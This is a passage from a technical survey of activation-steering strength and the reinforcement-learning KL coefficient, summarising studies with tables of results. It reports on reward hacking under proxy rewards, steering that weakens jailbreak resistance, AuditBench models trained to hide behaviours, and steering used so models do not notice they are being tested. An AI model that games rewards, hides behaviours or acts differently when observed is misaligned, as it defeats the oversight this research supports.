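Adding αv changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) study the two effects separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They describe direction with a concept score, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering vector. The score is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

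The same α can produce different concept scores for tokens whose activations differ in length. Suppose v has length 1 and two activations, of lengths 10 and 20, are at right angles to it. Adding 10v gives the shorter one a concept score of 0.71 and the longer one 0.45. Raising either activation's score from 0 to 0.3 takes an α equal to 0.31 times that activation's length, while raising it from 0 to 0.7 takes 0.98 times the length and also makes the activation 40 per cent longer.

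Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether an activation's direction or its length carries the concept by training linear classifiers on activations from seven models, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with full activations, 92.4 with activations scaled to length 1, and 53.4 with length alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy with length alone never exceeded 58 per cent.

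This is strong evidence that direction carries these concepts. Length can still affect the output, because each later layer reads a normalised copy of the activation but adds its update to the full-length original. The same update therefore changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

### Steering methods at matched concept scores

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of using the same vector:

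| Method | Change to each activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Adds the same αv to every token | Changes |
| Rescaled addition | Adds the same αv, then restores the original length | Kept |
| Matched addition | Chooses α for each token to reach a target concept score | Changes |
| Targeted rotation | Turns each token to a target concept score | Kept |
| Fixed rotation | Turns every token by the same angle | Kept |
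| Scaled rotation | Turns each token to a target score, then multiplies its length | Chosen |

Three of the methods reach the target score for every token. For the other three, the strength was adjusted until the average score matched the target. Steering was applied at three-quarters of each model's depth. The evaluation covered perplexity on Wikipedia text, relative to the unsteered model, and success on each dataset's own task, such as producing positive reviews.

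Matched addition and targeted rotation give each activation the same direction. The only difference is that targeted rotation keeps the activation's original length. At high concept scores, targeted rotation caused much higher perplexity than matched addition. Keeping the original length therefore reduced quality in this comparison, although some researchers had recommended it as a way to protect quality.

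But length can't be the whole explanation, because fixed addition and rescaled addition also differ only in length, and their results were nearly the same. Fixed rotation did much more damage at high concept scores than rescaled addition, although both keep the activation's length and have the same average concept score. They differ in how they distribute the change across tokens. The first token may be part of the reason, because its activation is unusually long in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector barely turns such a long activation, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other.

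Scaled rotation tests length directly, by holding the concept score constant and changing only the length. These are averages for rotation with the original length and with 20 per cent extra length:

| Concept score | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Task change, original length (points) | Task change, 20% longer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
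| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Extra length helped most at a score of 0.7, where it cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This has little practical value because perplexity was still 83.5 times its unsteered level. At 0.3, where the models kept most of their predictive ability, length hardly mattered. The benefit is most relevant around 0.5, but perplexity there was still six times its unsteered level. Raising the score from 0.3 to 0.5 added only about 1 point to the task result, and raising it further to 0.7 lowered the result.

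Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information about the context. If an activation starts at right angles to v, rotating it to a concept score of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the rest of its content to 71 per cent. If the length also grows by 20 per cent, 86 per cent remains, and matched addition leaves all of it. In another test, they kept the length and concept score fixed but turned the remaining content by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by a little over a fifth, so this content matters for prediction.

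These experiments used only one layer per model and one way of building the vector, but they show that a single α can affect tokens very unevenly. Some newer methods adjust the strength automatically. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation already points towards the wanted behaviour. It also reduces or switches off steering for prompts unlike the examples it was fitted on.

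## Steering vectors: losses in coherence, knowledge and related behaviour

A steering vector can make a model repeat itself, lose knowledge, or change a related behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Each loss needs its own test, because a model can stay fluent while its knowledge or its safety gets worse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the term specificity for how well steering changes the target property and nothing else. They divide it into three parts:

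- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. ("Control" here has its experimental sense of something held constant.)
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up when the inputs shift, for example under attack.

Their main test case is overrefusal, where a safety-trained model rejects harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests while it still refuses harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Where a method had a coefficient, they chose the value that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a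 vector built from the difference between two averages:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests (same source as training data) | 84% | 92% |
| Answers harmless requests (harder, different source) | 43% | 58% |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45% | 50% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

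A jailbreak is text that disguises a harmful request or persuades the model to answer it. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly changed little, and never fell by more than 10 points.

Changes in fluency and benchmark scores were statistically insignificant except for one method on Qwen-2.5-7B, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 per cent. Each test had only 500 questions, so a statistically insignificant change could still be real, and a 7-point fall on MMLU would matter to most users.

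Goyal and Daumé also tried to protect refusal directly. One method removes the part of the vector that it shares with genuine refusal, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, possibly because jailbreaks make the model represent harmful requests as if they were harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of activations, jailbroken requests lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests would affect both. This evidence is only suggestive because the plot leaves out most of the information in the activations.

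A second test case, in which the vector makes the model trust a supplied passage over its own memory, had a similar result. The passage might state that Duke won the 1994 college basketball title, which Arkansas won. Steering made all four models follow such passages more often, and accuracy without any passage hardly changed. But when the passage was about a different year's title, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in every combination. With one vector, Qwen's accuracy fell from 25 to 4 per cent. The models had apparently become more willing to use any passage, even an irrelevant one.

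Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that side effects can also depend on the language of the prompt. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, trying a range of strengths for each method with adjustable strength. On the smaller model, a difference-of-averages vector raised concept expression by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in four other languages. However, relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods in this comparison, which included some prompting and fine-tuning methods.

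Side effects generally grew with strength, but some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains vanished or became losses. This suggests the gains came from something in the vector that was useful for those tests, rather than from small disturbances in general.

### Control and quality in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability from 100 pairs of contrasting texts each, and tried coefficients from −5 to 5. These are average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles:

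| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Prompt asking for the property, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Sentiment responds smoothly over this range. Topic barely moves between 0 and 1 and rises more between 1 and 2. Readability improves up to 1 and then gets worse, and individual scores vary much more at 2 than at 1.

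Braun and colleagues compared the summaries with reference summaries to find where quality begins to fall. In Llama 8B, quality was stable for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and then declined steadily, so sentiment steering has a useful range. Toxicity steering has no such range, because quality dropped substantially above a coefficient of 1, while toxic text appeared only from 2 upwards.

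As steering strength increased, the summaries got worse in two stages. They first stayed readable but contained invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then became repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, probably because it is easier to make a text simpler than happier without changing its facts. A coherence score wouldn't detect the invented facts, so someone who relied on it alone would set the coefficient too high.

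Steering sometimes affected related properties. In Qwen 32B, the toxicity vector made summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector did not make them noticeably more toxic. Side effects between two properties therefore need to be tested in both directions.

Prompts asking for a property had almost no effect on quality, and combining them with a vector reduced the coefficient needed. In Gemma 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction with a coefficient of 0.5, while the vector alone needed about 1.5. This fits the earlier finding that examples in the prompt shift the response curve sideways. At equal coefficients above about 1, the combination could damage summaries more than the vector alone, so its advantage comes from using a lower coefficient.

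The useful range also depends on how detailed the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency peaked at moderate strengths. This pattern was clearest for broad targets. The gains were smaller and less consistent for detailed ones, so a higher coefficient may not add much precision.

### Moving activations to a target

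Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already show the desired behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two methods that don't steer those tokens. Both methods measure how far a token's activation lies along the steering direction, and steer the token only if that distance is below a boundary between good and bad examples.

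The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same point on the good side. The mirror method moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

new position = old position + 2α × (boundary − old position)

With the mirror method, if the boundary is at 0 and α is 1, a token at −2 moves to 2 and a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1. At α = 4, they move to 14 and 0.7. The method therefore moves borderline tokens only slightly, whereas the target method can move them a long way.

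Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect by steering. In the honesty scenarios, the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. A judge model scored honesty or compassion, and separately coherence, from 0 to 100. For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 90 per cent or more of its normal level:

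| Trait | Method | Coefficient | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering | – | 24 | 94 | 82 |
| Honesty | Uniform | 4 | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty | Target | 36 | 77 | 87 | 66 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 4 | 62 | 89 | 79 |
| Compassion | No steering | – | 25 | 88 | 82 |
| Compassion | Uniform | 2 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion | Target | 24 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
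| Compassion | Mirror | 3 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

The two methods measure their coefficients on different scales. For uniform steering, a coefficient of 1 equals the gap between the averages of good and bad examples. For the target method, the coefficient is how many standard deviations the target lies beyond the good average, so a coefficient of 36 puts the target far beyond a typical honest response.

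Steering for honesty barely reduced coherence with any of the three methods, but MMLU accuracy fell by 13 points with uniform steering and by 16 with the target method. The target method did so badly because ordinary text, including MMLU questions, often fell near or below Llama's honesty boundary. The method treated these neutral tokens as dishonest and moved them to the distant target.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the two selective methods preserve capability better than uniform steering. The mirror method loses the least capability, but it also changes both traits the least, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. A fairer test would compare MMLU accuracy at equal trait scores. Results also differ between models. On Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering raised honesty to 80, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method, while coherence was 92 or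 93 for all three.

The selective methods have a clearer advantage at high coefficients and in long conversations. With uniform steering for compassion at a coefficient of 4, Llama's responses grew from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. At high coefficients, its MMLU accuracy fell below 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Over ten-turn conversations at the chosen coefficients, responses under uniform steering became less coherent, and repeated phrases within a response rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. Repetition stayed stable with the mirror method.

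### Why cross-entropy can fall before it rises

According to the theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues described earlier, steering in either direction raises average cross-entropy. But Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama, cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen coefficient for both selective methods and for uniform steering towards compassion. The only exception was uniform steering towards honesty, where cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients and had no minimum near the chosen one.

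The results are compatible because they measure different things. The theorem is about how well a steered model predicts ordinary text that the unsteered model has learned to predict. Herbster and colleagues instead have the steered model write a response, then measure how predictable its first 50 tokens are to an unsteered model with an honest or compassionate system prompt. The steered model starts with a malicious prompt, so moderate steering can make its text more predictable to the scoring model.

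Suppose the scoring model gives a probability of 0.9 to admitting a mistake, 0.099 to denying it and 0.001 to gibberish. If the unsteered malicious model admits the mistake 10 per cent of the time and otherwise denies it, cross-entropy is 2.09 nats. If moderate steering raises admissions to 80 per cent and the rest are denials, cross-entropy falls to 0.55. If strong steering produces 60 per cent admissions and 40 per cent gibberish, cross-entropy rises to 2.83.

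The simplified model behind the theorem also allows a fall when the text and the starting model don't match. For any fixed set of texts, the slope of the cross-entropy is

average M under the steered model − average M in the texts

where M is a token's log-odds for the target concept. The theorem assumes that the two averages are equal at α = 0, so the slope starts at zero. If the texts are honest and the model starts out dishonest, the slope starts below zero, and cross-entropy falls until the averages match.

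The fall in cross-entropy therefore shows that steering has undone some of the malicious prompt's effect, but the model may still have lost other abilities. The target method's honesty coefficient was near the minimum for Llama, yet the MMLU score still fell by 16 points. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, where cross-entropy for honesty stayed close to its malicious level with both selective methods.

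### Steering only when needed

Braun and colleagues tried a simple conditional rule that leaves a token unsteered if its activation already lies further towards the target than the average positive example. In Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to summaries but usually also weakened the intended effect. A lower fixed coefficient might have achieved the same result, as with repairs to image guidance.

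Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, vary the strength continuously. They train a small classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted examples, such as toxic text, from a control set that steering should leave alone. The classifier's output g lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength for each token:

new activation = (1 − g) × original activation + g × steered activation

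The control set addresses the target method's problem with MMLU. A boundary between honest and dishonest text may put neutral text on either side, but a classifier trained with neutral examples can learn to ignore neutral text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that adding their classifier to several steering methods reduced toxicity with less loss of general performance. Because they compare whole trade-off curves, a stretched scale can't explain the improvement. They also applied the method to an image generator.

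Conditional methods depend on recognising which inputs need steering. If jailbroken requests produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, as in the plots by Goyal and Daumé, a classifier trained on ordinary harmful requests would probably miss some of them.

### Different effects on different prompts

An average response curve can rise while many individual prompts respond in the wrong direction. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun built vectors with seven types of prompt and tested each on 500 examples per dataset. Every type worked on average, but between 29 and 43 per cent of examples moved away from the target, depending on the type. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

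Suppose steering with a coefficient of 1 raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 3 on half the prompts, has no effect on 20 per cent, and lowers them by 1 on the other 30 per cent. The average effect is a rise of 1.2. If the effects are proportional to the coefficient, doubling it raises the average to 2.4 but also increases the drop on that 30 per cent from 1 to 2. A developer looking only at the average would think the vector works and might increase the coefficient.

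*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, who found that many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength they tried, and that some concepts moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. They also found that spurious biases explained much of the effect on individual inputs, so a vector can seem to work for reasons unrelated to the intended behaviour.

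### Flat curves from faulty vectors

If the output hardly changes as the coefficient rises, the model may be counteracting the vector, or the vector may represent the behaviour poorly. In the thesis on unreliability, vectors built from the same data with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07, which is almost at right angles, to 0.86. The direction found for a behaviour therefore depends on how the vector is built.

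The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports cases where a model's activations contained a concept but steering had no effect, because the concept's direction at that layer did not line up with the output. In these cases, steering worked only at later layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. An experimenter who tested only an early layer would have seen a flat curve and might have attributed the failure to the model instead of the layer.

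Herbster and colleagues tested steering on AuditBench, a set of models each trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigator agent tries to discover. The agent succeeded in 42 to 44 per cent of cases without steering, 35 to 39 per cent with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, and 83 to 91 per cent with the new honesty vector and the selective methods. Steering could therefore help expose the hidden behaviour, although results with the original tool had suggested otherwise.

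Herbster and colleagues changed both the vector and the steering method, so their AuditBench results can't show how much each contributed. But on MASK, a separate honesty test, their vector raised Llama's score from 54 to 77 per cent even with uniform steering. Evidently, a good vector at a suitable layer can produce much of the improvement.

In the summarisation study, the models' response to toxicity steering looks more like resistance. The vector alone had no effect at moderate strengths, but combining it with a prompt for toxic text produced clearly toxic summaries in Llama 3B. The vector therefore seems to have had the right direction, and safety training probably suppressed its effect.

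A rising curve also does not prove that a vector's effect is specific to the target task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the others exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so a random control alone would have made the Qwen result look more specific than it was.

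### Whether steering will work on more capable models

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that the useful range of strengths will shrink as models improve. More capable models may be better at detecting and correcting weak steering, while strong steering will still make them incoherent. If any steering strong enough to avoid being corrected also makes the model incoherent, no coefficient will work. This would affect safety testing, where researchers use steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

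In a small experiment on Gemma 3 models, the post's author asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering the models towards "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before doing so. On two further questions, tested on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that produced a wrong answer also narrowed as model size increased.

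This is weak evidence about steering in general. The owl vector came from changing "hawk" to "owl" in a single sentence, so it was not designed to suppress the correct answer, "falcon". The coding test for lost capability had only five questions. The author suspects that specific false facts are unusually hard to induce, and that larger models store facts more redundantly. Either could narrow the range for false facts but not for style or honesty.

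Two more studies found that larger models respond less well to steering. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the peak effect on refusal shrank as model size increased across three models. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined score for success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 configurations and the larger one in 2, with no clear difference in the other 6.

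Braun and colleagues found the opposite in summarisation. Across thirteen models with up to 70 billion parameters, steering gave stronger control over larger models and did less damage at the same strengths. Herbster and colleagues also obtained large effects on a 70-billion-parameter model, though they did not test smaller versions of it.

The results probably disagree because the studies differ in the behaviour and vector they tested, as well as in model size. Braun and colleagues steered broad properties of a text, while the blog post described an attempt to override a known fact and the Llama 2 study steered refusal, which safety training reinforces. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. The forecast is plausible for simple vectors that contradict what a model knows or was trained to do, but current evidence does not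 support it for steering in general. A better test would be to rebuild the vector and search for the best layer and coefficient in each model, then compare how much of the behaviour each can show before quality falls.

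## The KL coefficient: how far training may move a model

Developers who use reinforcement learning have to choose its strength before training begins. They do this with the KL coefficient, β, in the objective

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. β multiplies the KL penalty, so a higher β means weaker steering towards reward.

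### Price and distance

β is a price, measured in reward per nat. At β = 0.1, moving the model 1 nat further from the reference is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.1 to the average reward. The KL divergence that the model has reached by the end of training is a distance, and β alone doesn't determine it.

The distance also depends on the rewards. In the four-response example used earlier, an ideal optimiser with β = 1 moves the model 0.53 nats. If every score were ten times as large, it would move the model 2.99 nats at the same β. The length of training matters too. A model trained at β = 0 doesn't move infinitely far, because developers stop after a limited number of updates.

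Some training methods change the effective KL coefficient from one prompt to the next. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. If half the group is right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a β of 0.04 is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.02 on the original reward scale. If only a tenth is right, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the equivalent coefficient is 0.012. The same β therefore restrains training less on prompts where the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

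### Variety as β approaches zero

As β falls, the ideal model puts more of its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one image scores higher than all others, the ideal model produces only that image in the limit as β approaches zero.

A KL penalty protects variety less than the formula suggests, because training learns only from images that the current model generates. Once the model stops producing some kind of image, the penalty has no examples to act on and can't bring that kind back. The study trained two versions of Stable Diffusion to raise PickScore, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

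| Model | Training | Reward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.27 | 79.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.59 | 36.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRIFT | 0.92 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.17 | 72.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.74 | 36.2 |
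| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 39.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DRIFT | 0.91 | 44.0 |

GRPO without a KL penalty cut the effective number of distinct images by about half, and adding the penalty reversed only a small part of the drop. The penalty didn't always lower the reward. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on the HPS v2 preference score, adding the penalty raised both the reward (from 0.54 to 0.60) and the Vendi score, a measure of diversity (from 40.8 to 44.1).

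DRIFT, the study's own method, makes three changes to GRPO. It trains on a cluster of similar images from a larger batch, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate the update. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. DRIFT reached much higher rewards than the penalised runs and produced slightly more variety, but far less than the untrained models. Over a whole sampling run, the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished image, so it changes which images get the highest total reward, contrary to the argument in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that it leaves the optimal model unchanged. This change is probably part of the reason the bonus works.

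The same limit applies to language models when a learned reward model scores open-ended text, since two responses rarely get exactly the same score. The limit is different for tasks with right and wrong answers, because many responses tie for the top score. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 12 per cent of the time, solves it with a diagram 8 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 80 per cent. Every right answer earns the same reward, so the tilt keeps the ratio of algebra to diagrams at 3 to 2. As β approaches zero, the ideal model uses algebra 60 per cent of the time and a diagram 40 per cent.

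At exactly β = 0, this protection disappears. A model that uses only algebra gets the same reward as one that uses both methods, and training reinforces whichever method the model happens to sample more often. A large β isn't safe either, since the small Qwen model trained at β = 0.3 did poorly at mathematics.

### Rise and fall under an imperfect reward

A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, so its score is a proxy reward. Optimising a model heavily for this score can lower the gold reward, which stands for what developers want. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

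Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning (PPO) or best-of-n selection.

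In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each set-up. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the KL coefficient.) If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

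Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used for the other.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. At a given distance, a penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, but it makes sense, because a penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct the proxy's errors.

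Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far optimisation goes. The fall must have another cause, such as noise with more extreme values or a systematic fault in the responses that score highest.

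### How training data limit the useful distance

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how these curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. For a proxy trained on M comparisons and a model that may move K nats, the greatest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

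In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. No method can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the square-root ceiling described earlier. The part with M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a method can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ × √(2 × log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

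Comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses gives the full ranking of that set. Choosing from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both the budget and the data are large.

The formula suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that is 8 nats, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats. The ceiling also rises slowly, by about 17 per cent when going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons at the same p. Developers can't easily measure p, so the rule is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than for setting one from scratch.

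The theory explains why gold reward levels off as the KL budget loosens, but not why it falls in real experiments. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and when a model optimises this proxy, loosening the budget never lowers the model's expected gold reward. The declines presumably occur because trained proxies depart from this ideal.

To test the scaling law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose the candidate response with the highest proxy reward. They varied the number of candidates up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any number.

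For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The first two figures are too close to show whether the square root belongs in the formula. For the two larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a model against the proxies, so the law still needs a test in reinforcement learning. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of comparisons always rose with the number of prompts, and either could have raised the peak. The experiment measured the height of the peak but not whether it occurs near log(pM) nats, so the budget rule has less support than the scaling law.

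### When the gold reward has a single peak

As mentioned earlier, Khalaf and colleagues proved that the gold reward changes direction at most once as strength increases. Their theorem covers methods in which more strength steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy rewards. Specifically, the ratio of an output's probability at a stronger setting to its probability at a weaker one must increase with proxy reward, and so must the rate at which its log-probability changes with strength. Best-of-n and the ideal tilt meet both conditions. The gold reward only has to be bounded.

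This conclusion is too general. Suppose responses between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy reward, and those in the top 2 per cent, have a gold reward of 1, and all others have a gold reward of 0. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward is 0.22 with one response, 0.24 with two, 0.16 with six and nearly 1 with several hundred, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n and the tilt if the gold reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. A proxy that is reliable except among its highest scores would meet this condition.

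With that condition added, the gold reward can respond to strength in four ways, depending on how it changes at the two ends of the proxy's range:

| Among low proxy scores, gold reward | Among high proxy scores, gold reward | As strength increases |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The average improves throughout |
| Rises | Falls | It improves, then worsens (reward hacking) |
| Falls | Rises | It worsens, then improves ("reward grokking") |
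| Falls | Falls | It worsens throughout |

A developer may see only part of the curve. If the gold reward starts to fall at a low percentile, even choosing the better of two responses lowers the average, because the peak is at a weaker strength than ordinary sampling.

Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. The gold scores might come from an expensive judge model. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the strength at which the slope of the average gold reward is zero. For a tilt, this is the strength at which the gold reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance. Below that strength, outputs with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher gold rewards.

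The same principle applies to raw scores. In the earlier example with four responses, where the top-scoring one is worthless, the average gold reward peaks at s = 0.96, or β = 1.04.

In one test, the proxy ranked responses wrongly only within the top 5 per cent of 60,000. With about 50 or more candidates, choosing at random with a tuned preference for higher scores earned about 10 per cent more gold reward than always taking the top-scoring response. Real curves can turn more than once, so plotting the whole curve is safer than trusting the first solution HedgeTune finds. HedgeTune sets the strength of selection among finished responses, and that setting doesn't translate directly into a β for training because trained models fall short of the ideal tilt.

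### Sweeps of β, and values near zero

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, trained the image generator SDXL separately at six values of β and scored its images for 500 prompts:

| β | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2869 | 0.3628 |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2919 | 0.3757 |
| 2,000 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.3752 |
| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2916 | 0.3763 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2910 | 0.3751 |
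| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2903 | 0.3752 |

All three scores are lowest at a β of 500, where training pushes the model hardest. They barely change between 1,000 and 10,000, so a developer could choose almost any β in that range, but they drop noticeably when β is halved from 1,000 to 500. These values mean little outside this set-up, and language-model developers often use a β of 0.1 or less.

The KL coefficient, β, has become much smaller for tasks with checkable answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that β in GRPO training fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and, in several cases, to zero. Its explanation is that when a rule checks the answers, there is no learned reward model for training to exploit.

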